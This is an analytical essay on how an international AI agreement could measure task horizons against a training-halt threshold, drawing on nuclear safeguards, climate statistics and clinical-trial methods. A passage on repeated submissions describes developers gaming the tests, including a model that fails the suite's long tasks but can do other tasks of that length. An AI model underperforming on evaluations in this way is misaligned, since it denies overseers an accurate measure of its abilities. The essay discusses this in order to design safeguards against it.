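People who favour a halt worry most about irreversible harm. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* accepts that setting a limit too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value, but considers setting it too high very dangerous, because a newly trained model that turns out to be dangerous may be impossible to contain. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

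How much worse a missed crossing is than a false alarm depends partly on the chance that the miss leads to disaster before a later test corrects it. If a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and that chance is 1%, the risk of disaster alone makes a missed crossing ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance is 0.01%, the risk adds only a tenth of the harm of a false alarm. Testing models on timed tasks will not settle which figure is closer. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help either, because the probability of a crossing required for a halt would then be zero, and even the weakest model would trigger one.

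Critics of a halt stress the benefits that better models would bring to medicine, science and ordinary work. They also point out that countries outside the agreement would keep training models. At the current doubling time, the longest task horizon in those countries would grow tenfold in a year.

Most of these losses would follow from any halt, including a justified one. A false alarm adds only the losses from stopping early. If the best model has a true horizon of six hours and the threshold is eight, developers would have reached the threshold in about a month and a half. The false alarm limits the world to six-hour models instead of eight-hour ones during the halt, and it gives non-members that much more time to catch up. Someone who objects to the whole loss is objecting to the agreement or to the choice of T.

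The terms of a halt can reduce the harm a false alarm does. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, allows for exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and lets the parties revise its limits. A false alarm would do far more harm if the halt also withdrew existing models.

Loss of trust in the body is harder to estimate. If the body halts an industry and turns out to be wrong, members may leave or ignore its next ruling, even if that one is correct. But an accused party can also attack a sound ruling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes. In 2025 Iran responded to an IAEA report on its nuclear activities with a statement, circulated by the agency, that questioned the agency's professionalism, objectivity and impartiality. Iran also suggested that sabotage might explain the uranium particles that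 inspectors had found. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* recounts that in 2022 Iran's president made returning to the 2015 nuclear deal conditional on the IAEA closing its investigation. Any adverse ruling therefore loses the body some cooperation, and C_false should include only the extra loss from being wrong. The body would also lose trust after a missed crossing, once a later test exposed it.

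False alarms and missed crossings also affect countries differently. Countries with leading AI companies would bear most of the losses from false alarms, while a disaster after a missed crossing could harm everyone. Countries without such companies will therefore probably favour a lower cutoff, even if all countries agree on the probabilities.

### Lowering the threshold instead

Anyone worried about missed crossings can ask for a lower T without changing the decision rule. MIRI takes this approach with computing power. Its draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of its estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It set this limit even though it did not consider even the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense.

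As with the three rules for a single estimate, changing the threshold T is equivalent to changing the rule only if every interval has the same width. In the running example, an eight-hour threshold with a cutoff of 0.64T and a 5.1-hour threshold with the best-estimate rule both trigger a halt when the estimate reaches 5.1 hours.

The table shows how the two approaches differ as the width varies, for parties who consider a missed crossing nine times as bad as a false alarm.

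| Interval reaches a factor of | Cutoff under the cost rule, T = 8 hours | Chance of missing an 8-hour model if T is 5.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.1 h | 1.4% |
| 2 | 5.1 h | 10% |
| 3.5 | 3.5 h | 24% |

The cost rule moves the cutoff to keep the chance of missing an eight-hour model at 10%. A lower threshold would instead keep the cutoff fixed and let that chance vary with the quality of the test. Developers would probably prefer a fixed cutoff because they could plan around it, but it offers less protection when the test is poor.

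A ruling also means something different under each approach. If T is eight hours and the estimate is 5.1 hours, the developer can correctly say that it has probably kept to the agreement and that the chance of a false alarm is 90%. If T is 5.1 hours, the same estimate means that a breach is as likely as not. Governments may find an agreement with the lower threshold easier to enforce, though harder to sign.

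Lowering T can also improve the measurement. Few of METR's longest tasks have human timings, so a threshold of four or five hours would be based on better data.

The strongest reason to lower the threshold T is that nobody knows which horizon is dangerous. More tasks and timings would narrow the interval around a model's horizon, but they would not show where the danger starts. The margin for that uncertainty belongs in T, separate from the margin for measurement error, which belongs in the decision rule. MIRI's margin is almost entirely for uncertainty about where the danger starts, because a developer can count a training run's operations fairly well.

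The parties can also express the threshold's margin as time. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. If the parties to an AI agreement wanted a year between the threshold and a dangerous horizon, they would need to set T at a tenth of that horizon, assuming the current doubling time holds.

Lowering the threshold and adopting the upper-end rule to guard against the same measurement error counts that error twice. Suppose negotiators think a 16-hour horizon is dangerous, set T at eight hours to allow for measurement error, and then adopt the upper-end rule for the same reason. Training would have an even chance of being stopped at a true horizon of four hours, a quarter of the level that worried them. To prevent this, the agreement should record how much of T is margin and what the margin is for. The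 parties will also need that record to decide whether to raise T when the tests improve.

### How nuclear safeguards set the numbers

The IAEA has used explicit tolerances for decades. At plants that handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas, its inspectors compare the amount in the operator's records with the amount present. The difference, known as material unaccounted for, is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency must decide how large a difference could mean that someone has taken material for a weapon.

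Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces the numbers to an advisory group that worked on them for several years and reported in 1977. The group offered its figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The definitions have changed little since, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives most of the current values. The timeliness goals below come from the 2001 edition because the 2022 edition mentions such goals but doesn't list them.

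| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium; 75 kg in low-enriched uranium |
| Detection probability | Chance of catching the removal of that amount | 90% (high), 50% (medium) or 20% (low) |
| False alarm probability | Chance that the statistics point to missing material when nobody has diverted any | Small, for example 1% |
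| Timeliness goal | Target time for detecting a diversion | One month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium; three months if it is in spent fuel; one year for low-enriched or natural uranium |

The IAEA put the false alarm probability at 5% or less in the 2001 edition, which listed only the high and low detection levels. It said the probability was kept low to limit the number of false anomalies that inspectors would have to investigate.

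High detection probabilities are expensive. To decide how many of N containers to measure, inspectors use the formula

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right)$$

where β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion and D is the number of containers someone would have to empty to get a significant quantity. If a store has 100 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, D is 8. Inspectors have to measure 26 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one empty one, but only 3 for a 20% chance. Even then, the real detection probability can be lower, because an instrument may fail to recognise a container that someone has tampered with.

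A task-horizon agreement has no equivalent of the significant quantity. The IAEA does not promise to detect the loss of every gram, and a treaty body cannot promise to detect a horizon one minute over the limit. It can promise to detect a horizon of k times the threshold, where

$$k = e^{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\sigma}$$

and z_α and z_β are the normal values for the false alarm cap and the acceptable chance of a miss. With 1% false alarms and 90% detection, they add up to 3.61. If the interval reaches a factor of two each way, k is 3.6, so an eight-hour threshold would reliably catch only models with horizons of about 29 hours or more. If it reaches a factor of 3.5, k is 10. Bringing k down to 2 would require an interval of about a factor of 1.46 each way, narrower than any METR interval in the earlier table. Negotiators can choose any two of the error rates and k, but the third then depends on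 the quality of the test.

Detection goals can demand more than the measurements can deliver. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plants that process plutonium, as *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts. By Cochran's figures, a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium, and its inventory difference is typically 0.5 to 1% of that, or 40 to 80 kg. If the standard error were 40 kg and the false alarm probability 1%, inspectors would detect a loss of 8 kg about 2% of the time. To detect it 90% of the time, they would need a standard error of about 2.2 kg.

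Cochran also criticises the values themselves, citing an earlier proposal by his organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. He considers the timeliness goals too long as well. The IAEA estimates that a prepared country could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but it aims to detect the diversion within a month. Even detection within 10 days would leave too little time for diplomacy. For a halt on AI training, the acceptable detection delay likewise depends on how long governments need to respond, and on how quickly horizons grow.

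Detection probabilities are unsuitable for some activities. For undeclared nuclear sites, *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* describes a plan to set targets for how often the agency performs certain analyses and visits. A treaty body cannot calculate its chance of finding models that developers have not disclosed, so it could set similar targets for its own analyses and visits.

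### From an alarm to a finding

The IAEA's 1% is a tolerance for false alarms, which only open an inquiry, and not for false accusations. The agency treats a significant difference in the inventory as a possible anomaly and looks for an innocent explanation. If the country's answers are inadequate, it can seek a special inspection with wider access. Only a discrepancy that nobody can explain may lead to a determination that material is missing.

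Follow-up is essential because diversion is rare. Suppose one inventory check in 1,000 involves a diversion, and the test has a 90% detection probability and a 1% false alarm probability. Only about one alarm in 12 would then be real. Task horizons are different because some model will eventually cross any threshold if progress continues. An alarm for a model near the threshold is therefore much more likely to be real than an alarm at a typical nuclear plant. But a halt is far more disruptive than a round of questions, so a treaty body that adopts the 1% figure should also adopt the follow-up.

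Follow-up can take years and still end without certainty. IAEA inspectors found traces of man-made uranium at Iran's Marivan site. The National (2023) reported that Iran attributed the traces to equipment from a mine that another country had operated there in the 1960s and 1970s. The IAEA called this "a possible explanation" and said it had no more questions about the particles. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) says that two years later the agency concluded Marivan had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme.

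## Combining the evidence from successive models

The rules so far base each ruling on one evaluation of one model. By the time the longest task horizon nears a threshold, the body will also have results for many earlier models, which it could pool into a single estimate with a narrower interval. Whether pooling helps depends on whether the agreement makes each ruling about one model or about the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day taken together.

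Suppose the threshold is eight hours and results from the leading models put the frontier at about 12 hours. A small developer then releases a model that tests at four hours. The leading models' results are strong evidence that the frontier has crossed the threshold, but almost no evidence about the small developer's model. If the halt binds every developer, it makes sense to judge the frontier and pool results across developers. If each ruling restricts only the company that made the model, that company can fairly object to being judged on other companies' results.

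An agreement that applies once "an AI system" reaches T takes effect when the first system does. The frontier then means the best model, which may be well ahead of the typical leading model, so an estimate pooled from several models can still be below T after the best model has reached it.

### A trend line

METR already pools results to estimate the doubling time. As *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes the method, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of its estimated horizons by release date:

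$$\ln H(t) = a + bt$$

The doubling time is ln 2 / b, and the height of the line at today's date is an estimate of the frontier. With n models released at dates tᵢ, and results that scatter around the line with standard deviation s, the log error of that height is

$$\sigma_{\text{line}} = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar{t})^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}$$

where t̄ is the average release date. The second term grows with distance from the middle of the data, and today is always at the edge. With eight models at equal intervals, σ_line is about 0.65s on the date of the newest one. If each result is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the line gives the current frontier to within a factor of about 1.6. Eight independent tests of a single model would give that model's horizon to within 1.3. It takes about 14 models on a trend line to equal four tests of the same model.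 With a new leading model every 2.5 months, that is more than two and a half years of releases, over which the trend may well have changed.

The body also has to choose a start date for the trend line. If the last measurement is six months old, the frontier time horizon would have grown since then by a factor of 1.8 on METR's trend for 2019 to early 2025, 2.6 on its trend since 2023 and 4.2 on its trend since 2024. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, fitting only the models from 2024 and 2025 brought the forecast for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years.

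The estimate also depends on the shape assumed for the trend. Moss fitted four shapes to the results from METR's second suite, and all four matched the past about equally well. The average date for month-long tasks was September 2028 with a straight line and November 2027 with a curve that bends upward. The difference between the shapes is smaller for today's value than for a forecast, but it grows with every month since the last test.

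A body could choose the shape in advance by the method in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight shapes to the data up to a cutoff date and measured how badly each one predicted later models, mainly those of the next six months. It then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the test. It did this for METR's horizons, its own capability index, a set of mathematics benchmarks and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well. A pair of lines is an awkward legal rule because somebody has to decide that a second line has begun.

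The choice of models also affects the trend line. METR skips some releases, and trend lines of this kind usually include only models that beat every earlier one, which favours estimates that are high by chance. If four models had the same true horizon and independent errors of a factor of two, the highest of the four estimates would typically be about 1.4 times too high.

### A joint model of tasks and systems

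METR fits a curve to each AI system's results in isolation. A joint item-response model, the exam designers' technique that Nguyen and Fithian used, puts all the systems into one fit. It works in four steps:

1. Give each system an ability and each task a difficulty, and let the chance of success depend on the two.
2. Find the abilities and difficulties that best match every attempt by every system.
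3. Fit a curve that relates the difficulty of tasks to the time they take people.
4. Convert abilities into hours. A system's horizon is the human time at which a task of typical difficulty gives it an even chance.

Suppose a new system passes a task listed at 20 hours. If several systems with five-hour horizons have also passed it, the task is probably easy for AI despite its length. The joint model lowers its estimate of the task's difficulty, so the pass raises the new system's estimated horizon by less. METR's separate fits cannot make this adjustment, because one system's results don't affect another's estimate.

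The gain from joint fitting is limited because the conversion into hours still relies on the same human times and the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that the abilities from their joint fit, once rescaled, were almost identical to the horizons METR had estimated separately, with an R² of 0.996 for leading systems. On that suite, joint fitting would change only close rulings.

A joint model can also include release dates, but whether it should depends on what is being ruled on. Nguyen and Fithian used dates only to draw their charts. Moss modelled ability as a function of release date and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Including dates makes better use of sparse data for estimating where the frontier stands. But it can give two systems with identical results different horizons because one came out six months later. A developer could then lower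 its estimate by releasing early, and a lawyer could question whether the release date is relevant to what the system can do. For rulings about single models, the agreement should keep dates out of the fit. It should also freeze the task difficulties before each test, for the same reason that it would fix a shared slope in advance.

### Prediction from a broader index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, also by item-response methods. The index has no natural unit, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a trade-off of combining so many benchmarks. To convert it to hours, the body would take the models that have both an index score and a measured horizon, fit the logarithm of the horizon to the index, and use the fit to estimate a new model's horizon. It could do this within days of a release, without running any long tasks, and could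 continue once horizons exceed what the task suite can measure.

Relying on that last advantage is risky. One such reconstruction, by Naam, puts the frontier's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. If the 50% horizon is at least four times longer, as it was for the models Kwa and colleagues tested, it would be more than 100 hours. Faisal's article puts GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, at about 40 hours. The two figures may describe different models, but METR's second suite stops at 30 hours, so it cannot be used to test whether the relationship between index and horizon still holds at 100 hours.

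An index also provides less independent evidence than its number of benchmarks suggests. Any error shared by the horizons used to calibrate it will carry over into its prediction. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If models improve mainly at checkable tasks, the index and the horizon will both rise faster than the ability the parties care about, and each will appear to confirm the other.

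### The limit set by shared error

All three methods run into shared error, the error common to every model tested on the same tasks. If the long tasks in a suite happen to be easy for AI, every strong model gets too high a horizon. Averaging more models cannot reveal this. For n results that bear equally on the same quantity, such as the frontier at one date, the variance of the pooled estimate is

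$$\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{n}$$

where σ_own is the part of the log error peculiar to each result. Only the second term shrinks. The table starts from the running example, in which one result is uncertain by a factor of two each way, and shows the factor after pooling.

| Results pooled | No shared error | Half the variance shared | 80% of the variance shared |
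|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

If half the variance is shared between results, four results narrow the uncertainty factor from 2.0 to about 1.7, and more results can never bring it below about 1.6. A body that assumed independence would report 1.4 after four results and 1.2 after ten, and would halt or allow training with much more confidence than the evidence supports.

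The published intervals do not show what fraction of the error is shared across models, because METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model. The body could easily estimate this fraction by drawing one set of tasks in each bootstrap round, refitting every model's curve to that set, and recording the horizons. If the horizons rise and fall together from round to round, most of the error is shared.

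The single shared term is a simplification. Estimates of a ten-minute horizon and a ten-hour horizon depend on largely different tasks, so they share less error than estimates for two models of similar strength. Even a mistake in the common formula can affect weak and strong models differently. Removing the faulty regularization penalty from METR's code lowered the strongest models' estimated horizons but tended to raise those of weak models. Pooling therefore helps least among the few models closest to the threshold, where the body would most like to use it.

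Adding a second organisation's suite, with errors independent of the first's, can reduce shared error in a way that testing more models cannot. If half the variance is shared within each suite, testing four models on both would narrow the factor to about 1.5, which is better than testing any number of models on one suite. The suites would have to differ in more than their tasks, because organisations that hired the same kind of contractor would share any error in their estimates of how fast a "skilled human" works.

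### Ratios and doubling times

Shared error cancels when the body compares two models tested on the same tasks. If both estimates are 30% too high for the same reason, their ratio is still right. For two models with equal log errors,

$$\sigma_{\text{ratio}}^2 = 2\,\sigma_{\text{own}}^2$$

The ratio of two models' horizons contains error from both estimates. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of two and the models share half of their error variance, the ratio is also uncertain by a factor of two. The ratio is more certain than the individual estimates only when the models share more than half. If they share 80%, its uncertainty falls to a factor of about 1.5.

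In a January 2026 note, METR described the error bars on comparisons between models as "a bit smaller" than those on individual models' horizons, which gives a rough idea of how much of the error the models share. If the ratio of two models' horizons is uncertain by a factor of 1.8 and each horizon by a factor of 2, the models share about 64% of the variance, and pooling could never reduce the uncertainty in the horizon below a factor of about 1.7.

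The parties could define the threshold as a multiple of a reference model's horizon. For example, they might halt training once a model has four times the horizon of GPT-5 on the same tasks. Errors in the human times would then matter much less, and the parties would not have to settle whether GPT-5's horizon is two hours or four. But "four times GPT-5" has no fixed meaning in human working time, so the uncertainty would affect the choice of threshold instead of the ruling. The reference model also has to remain available, so the agreement would have to require its developer to preserve it. When METR moved to its second suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the first, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

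Doubling times also depend on ratios between horizons, so multiplying every horizon by the same factor raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope. This is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human times, including ones that shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

An error that affects only long tasks changes the slope of the trend line, but only slightly if the line covers a long enough period. The time horizon doubled about 14 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If the long tasks really took people half as long as the suite assumes, it doubled only 13 times, and the true doubling time is 7 or 8% longer than reported. A line that starts at 45 minutes covers only four doublings. The same error would reduce them to three, making the true doubling time a third longer than the measured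 one.

The long-run trend is robust, but the recent acceleration, which a treaty body would care about more, is less so. According to METR's note, METR researcher Tom Cunningham pointed out that a consistent error in estimating the lengths of untimed long tasks could distort the acceleration measured in 2025. The doubling time could also change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, as ErnestScribbler suspects, though this is untested.

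A reliable doubling time helps the body to plan because it gives the time the frontier needs to go from four hours to the eight-hour threshold, even if nobody knows to within several months when the frontier reached four hours. It does not establish whether the frontier has crossed eight hours.

### A sudden jump

Pooling treats a new model as one more member of a series. If the new model's true horizon is well above the trend, the earlier models pull its estimate down, and the effect is stronger when the record is longer and steadier. Suppose the threshold is eight hours, a trend line puts the frontier at six, and a new model tests at 16, which is also its true horizon. If it is the eighth of eight evenly spaced models, adding it to the fit raises the line at that date only to nine hours. If it is the twentieth of 20, the line rises to 7.2 hours, which is still below the threshold.

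The body could instead use the trend's forecast as its prior. If H₀ is again the expected horizon and τ its log error, the combined estimate is

$$\ln \hat{H}_{\text{pooled}} = w\ln\hat{H} + (1-w)\ln H_0, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

A more precise forecast gets more weight, which is appropriate as long as the model follows the trend. The next table shows the chance of declaring a crossing under the best-estimate rule when the threshold is eight hours, the trend predicts six hours, and the model's own result is uncertain by a factor of two.

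| True horizon | Own result alone | Forecast trusted to a factor of 2 | Forecast trusted to a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 h | 21% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 12 h | 87% | 63% | 11% |
| 16 h | 97.5% | 87% | 34% |
| 24 h | 99.9% | 99% | 77% |

Pooling evidence from successive models nearly eliminates false alarms when the forecast is right. But an organization that treats its forecast as accurate to within a factor of 1.5 will miss a jump to twice the threshold about two times in three.

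Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, then improvement two to three times faster than before. A trend line fitted to earlier models would have been too low for the first reasoning model and further off for each later one.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a less clear case. Its predecessor had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the second suite. METR's trend since 2023 implies a horizon of about eight hours for a model released 2.5 months later, but METR measured 12. Weighting the prediction and the measurement equally gives 9.8 hours, so Opus 4.6 would have crossed a ten-hour threshold on its own result but not on the pooled one. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so the evidence for a leap was weak, and pooling may have given the better answer.

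But the forecasts of that winter turned out low. In January 2026, the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By Faisal's account, the newest models were already at about 40 hours in November. One outcome at the edge of a forecaster's range proves little, though forecasts based on a trend line can be expected to come out low when progress speeds up.

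### Letting either result trigger a ruling

One safeguard is to declare a crossing if either the model's own result or the pooled result exceeds its cutoff, though this produces more false alarms. If each cutoff limits false alarms to 2.5%, the combined rate will be between 2.5% and 5%, depending on how much error the two results share. To guarantee at most 2.5% overall, the body could set each cutoff to allow 1.25%. With an eight-hour threshold, that raises the cutoff for a model's own result from 16 hours to 17.7.

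Without margins, the risk of a false alarm is higher. When the trend predicts less than T, any result high enough to bring the pooled estimate up to T is already above T. The model's own result therefore decides every case, and the six-hour model in the table is back to a 21% chance of a false alarm. When the trend predicts more than T, the pooled estimate reaches T more easily than the model's own result does. If the body expects 12 hours, to within a factor of two, a model with a true horizon of six hours would cause a false alarm 63% of the time. That rate may be acceptable if the ruling is about the frontier and the frontier really is at 12 hours, but it would be hard to defend in a ruling about that model.

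Another safeguard is to pool only when the new result is compatible with the trend. The body compares the gap between them with the uncertainty of both:

$$\frac{\ln\hat{H}-\ln H_0}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}} > 1.96$$

If the inequality holds, the body sets the trend aside and relies on the model's own result. With a forecast of six hours trusted to a factor of 1.5, this happens at estimates above 13.4 hours. This rule raises the chance of detecting the 16-hour model from 34% to 69%, but it also raises the false alarm rate for a model just below the threshold from about 1% to 7%. The body has to leave the new model out of the trend for this comparison, because including it would shift the trend line toward the new result and make that result look less surprising than it is.

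The check works best on large jumps. It would still miss a model at 12 hours most of the time, so the parties might prefer simply to restrict the use of pooled evidence. It could support a finding that the frontier has crossed T, but it could never clear a model whose own interval lies entirely above T.

### How climate scientists date the crossing of 1.5 °C

Climate scientists face the same trade-off between a steady estimate and a prompt one. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments pledged to pursue efforts to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, but did not specify how to tell when the world has passed that limit. El Niño and other natural variations can make a single year warmer than the underlying trend by a tenth of a degree or more. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore uses 20-year averages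 and dates the crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average exceeds the limit.

Nobody can calculate that average until the period is over, so confirmation comes about ten years after the crossing. At a warming rate of roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, the world would by then be near 1.75 °C. A treaty body that averaged the logarithms of the frontier's horizon over the past 12 months would face a much larger error, because the result would describe the frontier of six months earlier. At the current doubling time, that is too low by a factor of about three.

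Betts and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching 1.5 °C*, proposed removing the delay by averaging the past ten years of observations with forecasts for the next ten, so that the 20-year period is centred on the present. For 2022 this gave warming of 1.26 °C, with a range of 1.13 to 1.43 °C.

A body could likewise average six months of measured horizons with six months of forecast ones. A fairly bad forecast would not distort the estimate much. If the body assumed a doubling time of 3.6 months and the horizon instead started doubling every 207 days, its estimate of the present frontier would be only about 15% too high, because forecasts supply half the average and most of them are for the near future. The legal objection is that developers would face a halt based partly on models that nobody has built, and that nobody would build if the halt went ahead.

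In 2024, the global average temperature was more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels for the first full calendar year. Two papers examined what this implied about long-term warming. Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (*A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within the 20-year period that will reach the Paris Agreement limit*, 2025) looked at warming levels the world had already passed, from 0.6 to 1.0 °C. The first year above each level fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached that level. Climate simulations showed the same pattern for 1.5 °C unless countries cut emissions very steeply. Cannon (*Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach of Paris Agreement threshold*, 2025) studied the run of 12 months at or above 1.5 °C that ended in June 2024, and concluded that a run of more than 18 months would make a long-term breach virtually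 certain.

A single high estimate of a task horizon is better evidence of a crossing when horizons are rising from model to model than when they are flat. Suppose leading models arrive every 2.5 months at the current pace, the true crossing falls midway between two releases, and the estimates have independent errors of a factor of two. About 80% of the time, the first estimate at or above the threshold T would belong to either the last model whose true horizon is below T or the first whose true horizon is above it. That estimate would almost always come within four months of the crossing.

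That calculation fails if the models share much of their error, because they would then all cross the threshold early or late together. Estimates of global warming also share an error, because thermometers were sparse in the nineteenth century and the pre-industrial baseline is uncertain. Any mistake in the baseline shifts the estimate for every later year by the same amount, and another decade of good measurements will not reduce it.

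## Testing model after model without letting false alarms accumulate

A developer that wants to keep training for as long as possible will aim for a horizon just below the threshold T, so an agreement would tend to fill that region with models. Suppose the treaty body tests twenty of them with the lower-end rule, which gives a false alarm 2.5% of the time for a model just below T. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

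$$1-(1-0.025)^{20} \approx 40\%$$

With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm across the series would be 64%. If a single ruling halts training everywhere, this overall chance is the one that matters to the parties, and it is far higher than the 2.5% they thought they had agreed to.

The leading models add little to the total risk of a false alarm because their horizons pass quickly through the range just below T, where false alarms are most likely. At the current pace, with a new leading model every 2.5 months and the crossing midway between two releases, the last model below T has a horizon of about 0.79T and a 0.4% chance of causing a false alarm. Most of the risk comes from developers slightly behind the leaders and from those that deliberately stop just below T.

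The expected number of false alarms in twenty tests is 0.5 in every row of the table, but the false alarms cluster more when the models share more error.

| Error variance shared by all twenty models | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.3 |
| Half | 21% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 11% | 4.5 |
| All | 2.5% | 20 |

A cluster is rarer but harder to recognise as a mistake, because several models seem to confirm each other.

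### Submitting a model until it passes

A developer whose model has crossed the threshold can also use repeated tests to avoid a declaration. With an eight-hour threshold, one test under the lower-end rule misses a model with a 24-hour horizon 13% of the time. If the developer may submit the model five times, with fresh errors each time, and keep the lowest result, the rule misses it 49% of the time. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the general formula. If a bad version passes with probability η, at least one of G independent attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − η)^G, which approaches 1 as G grows.

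A developer who resubmitted an unchanged model on an unchanged suite would gain less than this, since only the variation between runs would be new. But developers can learn from each result. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case, a version that answers every stored benchmark case correctly and everything else incorrectly. The equivalent here would be a model that fails the suite's long tasks but can do other tasks of the same length.

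Their remedy is to test every version on newly simulated data and to make each attempt harder to pass than the one before. The r-th attempt gets a share 6/(π²r²) of the total error allowance, so the shares never exceed the whole allowance, however many attempts there are. If the parties accept a 10% total risk of clearing a model that has crossed the threshold, the first attempt gets 6.1%, the second 1.5% and the third 0.7%. In the running example, the body would clear the model at an estimate below 4.6 hours on the first attempt, 3.7 on the second and 3.3 on the third.

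Sun and colleagues tested the method on two AI agents, one that judges whether drug products are equivalent and one that decides whether to launch a product feature. A language model proposed ten updates to each agent. Without any checks, the agents' false positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% against a target of 5%. With the method, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given them. These tests used simulated data, which costs almost nothing to produce. A treaty body would have to create new eight-hour tasks and time people on them, so it should probably also limit the number of submissions.

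A subtler version of the problem arises if the body compares each update with the last model it cleared. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated a regulator approving successive versions of medical software. Under simple policies with no guaranteed error rate, performance regularly deteriorated with successive approvals, an effect drug researchers call bio-creep. Task horizons would creep upward instead, and if an agreement exempted updates that test within 25% of the last cleared model, ten exempt updates could multiply the horizon by more than nine. The body can avoid this problem by comparing every version with T itself.

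### Dividing the error allowance

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to keep false alarms from accumulating. Before testing starts, the body chooses a total false alarm allowance α and a number of tests n, then gives each test an allowance of α/n. The chance of at least one false alarm across the n tests cannot exceed α, no matter how the errors are related.

Dividing a 2.5% false-alarm probability equally among twenty tests allows 0.125% for each. For an eight-hour threshold, this raises the lowest estimate that counts as a crossing from 16 hours to 23.3. The chance of detecting in one test that a model with a 24-hour horizon has crossed the threshold falls from 87% to 53%. The rule now takes 5.6 months after the true crossing, instead of 3.6, to reach a 50% chance of declaring it.

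The correction also doesn't cover a twenty-first model. Giving each test a declining share of the false-alarm allowance, as Sun and colleagues do, would cover an unlimited series, but the cutoff would rise from 17 hours for the first model to about 32 for the twentieth. Because the frontier approaches T from below, the body would use most of its allowance on models that nobody suspects of having crossed T. It would do better to reserve the allowance for later tests, or for models that a developer's own forecast puts within a factor of two of T, as long as it fixes the division before seeing any results.

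Clinical trials use a more efficient method, alpha-spending, because researchers look repeatedly at one growing set of patients. Berry Consultants' *Alpha Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials* gives the example of a trial with up to 400 patients and early looks after 200 and 300. Each look gets its own error level, lower than the total. The usual boundaries differ in how much of the total error they allow at early looks. With five equally spaced looks and a total error level of 2.5%, Pocock's boundary requires a result 2.41 standard errors from the null value at every look, whereas O'Brien and Fleming's requires 4.56 at the first and 2.04 at the last.

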